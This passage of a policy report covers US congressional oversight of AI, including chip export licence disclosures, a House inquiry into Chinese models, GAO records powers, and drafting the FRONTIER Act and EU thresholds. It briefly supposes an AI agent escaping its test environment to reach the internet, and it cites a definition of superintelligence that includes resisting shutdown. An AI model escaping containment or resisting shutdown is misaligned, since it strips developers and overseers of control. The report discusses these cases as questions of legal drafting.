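The penalty has a precedent from December 2025, when Congress held back a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon supplied video of its strikes on suspected drug boats and several overdue reports. Travel money is a good choice because losing it inconveniences the leadership without delaying a weapon or a safety test. The word "misidentified" weakens the clause because the department decides when it has made a mistake. GAO's sample would help only if it included strikes that outsiders had questioned and the department had cleared.

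### The chip licence records

In the first of two recent investigations, the Commerce Department already had the facts, but the committee needed permission to publish them. Companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and their applications are normally confidential. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, however, the chair or senior opposition member of the relevant committee can request them, and the committee can publish them if it determines that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest".

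Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used this power on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese customers, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Commerce had approved 879,868, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000.

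The licences covered December 2025 to 11 May 2026, and none of the approved chips had shipped by the end of that period. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips concerned to China, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The totals do not give an approval rate, because some of the other 2.5 million chips may have been in applications still awaiting a decision. The committee's press release said the Pentagon had designated Alibaba a Chinese military company, which was true in November. But the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list only in June, after the approvals, while Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). Tencent is therefore the stronger example of Commerce approving a sale despite a warning.

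Every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion, meaning that the chips would end up with someone else, as "low". According to RedState, New York Times reporters visited the listed offices of two firms that were to install the chips and found them empty. A committee could now ask Commerce how often it checked applicants' ratings and how often it disagreed with them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the department carried out any serious security review. The released records can't settle whether it did, because they show the decisions but not the reasons for them.

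The minority used the same law in 2021, when Michael McCaul, then the committee's senior Republican, requested licence data for the suppliers of two Chinese companies, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The Democratic-led committee received the data in May and voted to release it in October. Commerce objected that an "arbitrary snapshot" would mislead people and that companies used only about half of all licences, according to Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. The objection had some merit, because 80 of the 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers covered goods that were not sensitive.

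Five years later the public again got data on old approvals but not on shipments. A committee can answer the complaint about snapshots by publishing the data every quarter, including refusals and deliveries. In 2026 the committee also published the data late, after the Times had reported on 7 November that Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese firms as buyers or server assemblers, and after Commerce had issued tighter rules on 16 November. In January Mast's committee had approved a bill to let Congress review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). Congress normally hears about big arms sales before they go ahead.

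### The inquiry into Chinese AI models

The other investigation had no official record to request. On 29 April 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote to two American companies, Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what they had said to the Chinese developers, and requested that employees attend a briefing (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Both companies' use of Chinese models was already public. The committees later also questioned the delivery company DoorDash.

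The joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee came out on 20 November. Its foreword lists document requests, written answers, the companies' internal evaluation records, classified briefings and closed-door roundtables, but no subpoena. The companies may have cooperated partly because both chairmen had the power to issue one. Their answers were fairly detailed. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), Airbnb explained that closed models offered less flexibility, and DoorDash described how it treats all model output as untrusted. Cursor told the committees that it might phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", Reuters reports in *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*.

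There was much less evidence of harm. According to Yeni Şafak, the report did not establish that using the models had led to a cyberattack or data leak at any of the three companies. Uren found its account of specific risks "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have faults that ordinary tests miss. That criticism is fair for the three companies, but the report is more convincing on what the models could do for an attacker. It cites an American developer's September finding that a new Chinese model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The inquiry took nearly seven months, so the models became considerably more dangerous while it was under way.

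Three companies also can't show how common Chinese models are. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, reported that 60% of American usage in August, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), went to models that anyone can download, most of them Chinese. According to the report, such data may greatly understate the use, because a company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't appear in OpenRouter's figures. But OpenRouter's customers may be unusually keen on cheap models, which would make the figure too high. The committees could have put the same five questions to 100 companies chosen at random and published the results without names. The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would answer the question better than another round of letters.

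The committees made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and a list of the AI components in each product. None had become law by early December. Both chairmen lose their posts in January, and the select committee will continue only if the House votes to renew it. Democrats could continue the least partisan part of the work, finding out where the models are running.

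### Whistleblowers

Neither investigation depended on an insider, but committees need one to answer some questions. A committee can ask for a document only if it has some reason to think the document exists, and an employee can often provide its title and date.

Legal protection for employees who disclose information depends on their employer. A 1912 law gives federal workers the right to provide information to Congress. Intelligence staff who want to report secret information usually have to go through an inspector general first, and Trump's dismissals of inspectors general have made that route less reassuring. Employees of many federal contractors are protected if they tell a member of Congress about serious mismanagement or danger in a government contract. An engineer whose company sells AI only to the public generally has much less federal protection, particularly for reporting a danger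 that breaks no rule. In 2026 a House committee approved export control bills that would protect people who report violations, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

Companies can also use contracts to discourage employees from speaking out. In 2024 reporters found that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later testified to the Senate about AI research, was among those who refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public.

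Insiders can be wrong, or angry about something unrelated, and they usually see only part of the company. The committee should confirm an accusation with a document or a second person before repeating it. It should also avoid identifying its source indirectly, because a precise question to the company about a team of eight people can reveal who talked.

### GAO's right to records

The GAO can ask an agency for its records without a whistleblower's tip or a committee chair's permission. If the agency refuses, the GAO can send a formal demand, report the refusal to Congress and eventually sue. The president or the budget director can block the suit by certifying that releasing certain kinds of records would substantially harm the government's work.

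The GAO has rarely used its right to sue for records. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for his energy task force's records. A judge dismissed the case that December, mainly because the dispute belonged to Congress and no committee had taken it up, and the GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress passed a law confirming that the GAO can sue. The GAO has sued only once under the separate Impoundment Control Act, which limits a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved. That suit was against President Ford, over housing funds, according to POGO.

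The House spending bill for 2027 would cut the GAO's budget and, according to POGO, limit its power to sue for information under the Impoundment Control Act. The GAO might keep its older right to sue for other records, but the limit would still matter because an agency's lawyers cooperate more readily when refusal could end in court. The GAO has hardly used the power in fifty years, which supporters of the limit can cite in its favor but which also suggests that the GAO has not abused it. A lawsuit would in any case be too slow for a technology that changes every few months, so a committee should be ready to subpoena the records itself as soon as the GAO reports a refusal.

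### Recognising a weak hearing

Most hearings leave a transcript, and a reader can judge from it whether members learned anything.

| In the transcript | Why it is a bad sign | What a stronger hearing contains |
|---|---|---|
| Long speeches that end as the time runs out | The witness never has to answer | Short questions, early in each member's turn |
| "Do you take safety seriously?" | Only one answer is possible | "How many of your 64 planned efforts are finished?" |
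| "We'll get back to you on that" | The subject disappears | A date for the answer, and the answer printed in the record |
| Every member starts a new subject | The witness can outlast a hard question | The next member repeats the question |
| Nobody mentions a document | The witness controls the facts | A page number and a request to explain it |

Much of the difficulty in getting full answers at hearings comes from the usual five-minute limit on each member's questioning. A U.S. House committee with 40 members can question a witness for more than three hours without anyone asking a fourth follow-up. House rules let a committee give chosen members or its staff a longer turn, but few chairs do this because the other members would have to give up time on camera.

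At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, said the Pentagon often struggles with "too little clarity in who is responsible for what" on AI. He was right, as the department's Responsible AI Working Council had not met since the previous year. If members had asked for the date of its last meeting, they would have learned this months before the council resumed and more than a year before the GAO's report.

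Sometimes a single answer makes a hearing worthwhile. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang testified that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. In every application in the released records, Nvidia had described the risk of diversion as low. The next questions should be when Huang's view changed, what evidence changed it and whether Nvidia has told Commerce.

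Staff can check in about an hour whether a hearing produced information. They can mark every question that asked for a fact, count how many got one, and cross out the facts that were already in the witness's written statement. The next morning, they can send the unanswered questions to the witness in writing, with a deadline. Hearings can also have other purposes, such as warning an industry that a law is coming, and a member's speech may serve that purpose well.

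## Writing rules that do not go out of date

After an inquiry, a committee may conclude that a new law is needed. The technology will keep changing while Congress debates the bill and agencies write the regulations to implement it. The drafters therefore have to decide which details to set in the statute and which to leave open.

### Drafting choices

| Choice | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
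| Put a technical number in the statute | Companies know whether the law covers them | Only a new law can change it |
| Let a regulator change the number | An update can take months instead of years | The regulator may never use the power, or may use it to exempt companies |
| Require an outcome | Companies can switch to better methods | It can be hard to tell in advance whether a company has complied |
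| Require a method | Inspectors can check it easily | The method may become useless |
| Add a sunset clause | Congress has to look at the law again | The law can lapse during an unrelated dispute |
| Set a review date | Nothing lapses if Congress is busy | Congress can ignore the review |
| Require reports of incidents | Lawmakers get evidence for the next law | Companies may argue that an event does not count |

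Most bills combine several of these. A rule tends to last if it does not depend on how the technology works. For example, the GENIUS Act requires stablecoin issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens.

A sunset clause can end a law that most legislators want to keep. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about attacks. Its ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and the protection lapsed for about six weeks although most members of Congress wanted to keep it. A draft AI bill of June 2026 would extend the act to fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Sunsets suit detailed restrictions better than reporting duties, because outdated restrictions do more harm than outdated reports, which mostly waste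 time. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a one- or two-year term for any detailed rules Congress writes on autonomous weapons.

The leading House bill on advanced AI, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would set a required outcome and let private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department choose the tests. The largest developers would have to reduce "catastrophic risk" until a model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The term covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The testing organisations could lose their licences if new technology made their methods obsolete. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this licensing approach and promotes it, praised the bill for not writing one testing method into law.

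The weakness is that a wrong judgement may become obvious only after a disaster. A company that expects enormous benefits could also justify a very large risk. Fathom describes the verifiers as accountable for real-world results, but the bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main penalty would be losing their licence. Developers would also choose and hire the verifiers.

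### The EU's computing-power threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach that figure. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents.

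Developers can predict this number before training starts, and an inspector can check it against their records. But computing power is only a substitute for what legislators care about, which is what the model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, the computing needed *t* months later to match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would be

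10²⁵ × 2^(−*t*/8).

After two years, matching the models legislators had in mind in 2024 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighth of the threshold, and after four years about 1.6 × 10²³. A developer could then build such a model and stay far below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. But there is also a reason to raise it, because the richest companies use more computing every year and the threshold catches more and more models that are no longer near the front.

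The Commission can change the number without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. The number also creates only a presumption. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model is not dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below it because of its abilities or its number of business users. This flexibility matters more than the choice of number because it lets the Commission deal with one unusual model without changing the number for everyone.

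The number appears to be unchanged as of early December 2026, but other parts of the act have fallen behind schedule. A code of practice for these models came out in July 2025, more than two months late. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on them began on schedule on 2 August 2026. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and policing, were due the same day, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the governments agreed to move the date to December 2027 for most of these systems and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. An adjustable threshold did not prevent this delay, which was caused by the missing standards.

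The FRONTIER Act would set the American threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. A Commerce Department official would have to review it at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it, presumably to reassure smaller companies that the law will not suddenly reach them. However, the bill also requires the official to set the threshold so that it covers the models that pose catastrophic risk. At Epoch AI's rate, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using a tenth of the computing after a little over two years. The official might then need to lower the threshold to keep covering dangerous models, but would have no power to do so. The bill's emergency powers would not apply to a dangerous model below the threshold either.

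Congress could instead define the models it worries about by their abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence defines it partly by whether a system can speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when someone tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That definition will not go out of date as models get cheaper, but somebody has to test for each ability, and existing models may already meet parts of the definition. The two approaches would work best together, with a computing threshold determining which models need testing and the test results determining which rules apply.

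### What Loper Bright changed

For forty years, American courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law as long as it was reasonable, a rule named after the 1984 *Chevron* case. The Supreme Court overturned the rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Fishing companies had challenged a regulation that made herring boats pay for onboard observers, a requirement the statute did not clearly authorise. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a law means, though they can consider the agency's view.

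Congress can still give an agency discretion if the law makes this clear. The Court mentioned statutes that expressly let an agency define a term and those that use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then check whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

The FRONTIER Act expressly directs the Commerce Department to write criteria for when a change to a model is a "substantial modification", so a court should respect reasonable criteria. But the Act also requires developers to report any "loss of control" of a model without defining the phrase or clearly giving anyone the power to define it. If an AI agent left its test environment and reached the internet, and the developer stopped it within an hour, the company might say that it never lost control. Under the old rule, the department's reasonable view would probably have settled the matter,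 but now a judge would have to decide, perhaps years later.

Careless drafting also matters more. The July bill refers several times to lettered subsections of its list of definitions, such as "subsection (l)", but the list has only numbered paragraphs. A judge would probably read "(l)" as the twelfth paragraph, since l is the twelfth letter, but that definition determines which models the law covers, and companies will pay good lawyers to read it closely.

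The safest wording puts a minimum in the statute and lets the regulator add to it. For example, Congress could define loss of control to include any case in which a model gains access to a system without its developer's permission, and let the department add further cases by regulation. A later administration could then remove its predecessor's additions but not the minimum. Companies benefit when a court interprets the statute, because the court's reading does not change with each president. That stability is less welcome when the technology has changed since the judge ruled.

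### The FRONTIER Act and its redrafting

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI bill on 4 June 2026. They split it up because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, which is fast for Congress.

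The table shows how the main terms changed. It draws on Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) for June, the bill for July, and Lau and colleagues for Trahan's November outline.

| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licensed outside check every six months | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Adds audits of AI that helps build new AI |
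| State laws on building AI | Frozen for three years | Overridden in three areas | Overridden only if weaker |
| Expiry | Three years, unless Congress renews | None | Full text not yet public |

The July bill would make developers report a serious safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, and within 24 hours if it threatened death or serious injury. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. This is a sensible use of expiry dates, because each order ends unless the facts still support it, while the power to issue orders remains.

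The bill would give Congress each emergency order within three days, but only an anonymised yearly summary of incidents, starting in January 2028. A committee would learn quickly about a dangerous model when the department acted, but might never learn which incidents the department had decided to leave alone, and those decisions most need checking. Sending the committees each incident report in confidence, within a week or so of its arrival, would fix this. The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary appoint the official in charge, so senators would have no confirmation hearing at which to get promises.

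Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote on a combined package in December. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan began reworking the bill after Democrats won the elections and may go ahead without Obernolte. H.R. 9925 expires on 3 January, along with other unfinished bills.

### Overriding state laws

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. The argument over preemption is partly about money and power, but preemption also affects how quickly rules can change, because a state can pass a law while Congress is still deciding which committee should handle a bill.

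The industry has tried several ways to block state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Negotiators dropped another attempt from the 2026 defence bill shortly before it passed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers, but would still let them regulate how people use AI and protect children. Its targets include safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

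Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules cost small companies most. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast people would adopt AI. The count of laws is better evidence, though many of the 131 probably have little to do with developers.

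*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, replied at the same event that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill no longer contains the three-year limit he was objecting to. Its override would last until Congress changed it, which should worry him more. In the June draft, the developers' duties and the freeze on state laws would both have expired after three years, so neither side could have kept the half it liked beyond that.

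Trahan's new version would set a floor, leaving stronger state laws in place. States could keep updating their rules, but someone would have to decide which laws count as stronger. Fiefia's own bill, which failed in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", shows why this is hard. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have given developers 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in the federal bill. It would also have let whistleblowers sue and made large chatbot companies publish child protection plans. A company and the state could disagree about whether such a law is weaker or stronger than the federal one. After *Loper Bright*, a court will decide unless Congress writes a test, such as comparing laws one duty at a time.

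### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and set up a board committee to receive the results (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

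The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Musk called it "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies grading only their own. His description is hard to reconcile with the promise of an independent evaluator, so a committee should ask whether the companies intend to evaluate each other or have an independent body do it.

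Voluntary controls can work. The day before the signing, OpenAI held back a planned model because internal tests found that it fell short of safety standards. But under the accord the results go to the company's own board, not to Congress, and a company that loses money by waiting may judge the next case differently. The text leaves open turning the steps into law later, which may be its most useful feature for lawmakers, since companies that have promised to hire outside evaluators will find it hard to argue that a law requiring them is unworkable. Until then, any committee can write to each company and ask who its evaluator is, when the first assessment will finish and which directors will read it.

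### Using the yearly defence bill

Most AI bills never reach a vote, but the yearly National Defense Authorization Act does. The 2026 act contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to Basumallik and colleagues. They include section 1535 on future AGI and a ban on some foreign products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The 2019 act effectively stopped the government from buying equipment from Huawei.

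The yearly schedule itself protects against outdated rules. If a deadline proves too short or a definition fails, the same committees can correct it twelve months later without finding a new bill to carry the change. Sponsors know this, and in November they tried to attach several limits on chip exports to the 2027 bill. Lau and colleagues report that Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, both supported adding chip restrictions. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Because the most advanced chips change every year, a permanent ban would need a definition that someone can update, or it would end up covering ordinary chips and missing new ones.

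The defence bill also has drawbacks as a way to make technology law. It works best for rules about the Pentagon, which buys much less AI than the rest of the economy. A few senior members settle the final text, often in December, and clauses can appear or disappear with little public explanation. Rules that apply to every AI developer should get a hearing in the committee that will oversee them.

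### Waiting for better evidence

The FRONTIER Act's history supports writing bills early as much as passing them late. Trahan added rules on AI that helps build AI only in November, four months after the bill was introduced, so a law passed in July would have left out what may be the most important subject. *Keeping Pace with AI* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that Anil Beephan, a Republican in the New York Assembly, asked fellow state legislators "what's too far?" Nobody has a good answer yet. But an unpassed bill is easy to change, which is a reason to write bills early.

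The case for acting now is that evidence may get harder to collect. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful. Michelle Hinchey, a Democratic state senator in New York, pointed to social media, where legislators waited and harm occurred before they acted. Companies hold most of the records, so waiting for evidence makes little sense if they don't have to provide any. A law requiring incident reports is the most direct way to find out whether stricter rules are necessary.

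Congress could therefore pass the reporting and audit duties first. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. A mistake in a reporting rule wastes some staff time, and Congress can correct it later. A mistaken limit on what companies may build could do far more harm, but so could having no limit, and the evidence is still incomplete. Time-limited emergency orders are a reasonable compromise if the official who issues them has good information.

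A group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier AI development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws. A pause would help only if Congress used the time. Congress held its first hearings on virtual currencies in 2013 and still has no law regulating the exchanges that trade them.

### Checking that agencies carry out the law

After a law passes, its duties may still not apply until a regulator acts. Under the July bill, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the Commerce Department licensed the first suitable one. If the department never licensed one, the duty would never begin. Even an efficient department would need time. If the president signed the bill in July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of December. If the department issued the first licence three months later, developers could wait until about March 2029 to hire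 a verifier. The first report could follow six months after that, by which time developers would have released and replaced several generations of models.

Congress addressed this problem in a 1984 hazardous waste law, which would automatically ban burying the wastes if the Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadlines for setting treatment standards. This gave industry a reason to want the rules on time, and the agency largely met the schedule. An AI law could similarly require government testers to assess the largest developers' models if nobody had a licence by a fixed date.

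A committee also needs a calendar of deadlines. In the sections that Basumallik and colleagues examine, the 2026 defence law set five AI deadlines for the Pentagon between April and August. Three came with a briefing or update for Congress, including one on new security rules for AI suppliers, due on 16 June, and one on safe environments for staff to test AI tools, due on 1 August. For the other two, a committee would have had to ask for an update. An aide can list each date with the responsible official's name, ask in writing a month ahead whether the work is on track, and get a new date in writing if it is not.

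Congress can use budgets both to fund rule-writing and to enforce its deadlines. A law that authorises money only permits Congress to provide it, which still takes a separate appropriations bill. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The July bill would require a new Commerce official to write three sets of rules within 180 days, but its only apparent source of money is a registration fee that covers the cost of registration. If the office missed that deadline, withholding its money would leave it with even fewer people to write the rules. Appropriators can instead hold back money from the department's leadership, as Congress did with the defence secretary's travel budget, or block a favoured project until the rules are out.

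A law can also fail without anybody announcing it. The first sign is often an unfilled post or a budget request with no money for the new duty. Later, the yearly report may repeat last year's paragraphs, or the number of waivers may rise each quarter. A report with no incidents may mean that nothing happened or that nobody reported it, so staff should compare it with the incidents in the press. They should also check for changes in vocabulary. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" wherever the law allows. An aide who searches an agency's 2027 budget only for "AI" may wrongly conclude that the agency has dropped a programme that the law requires.
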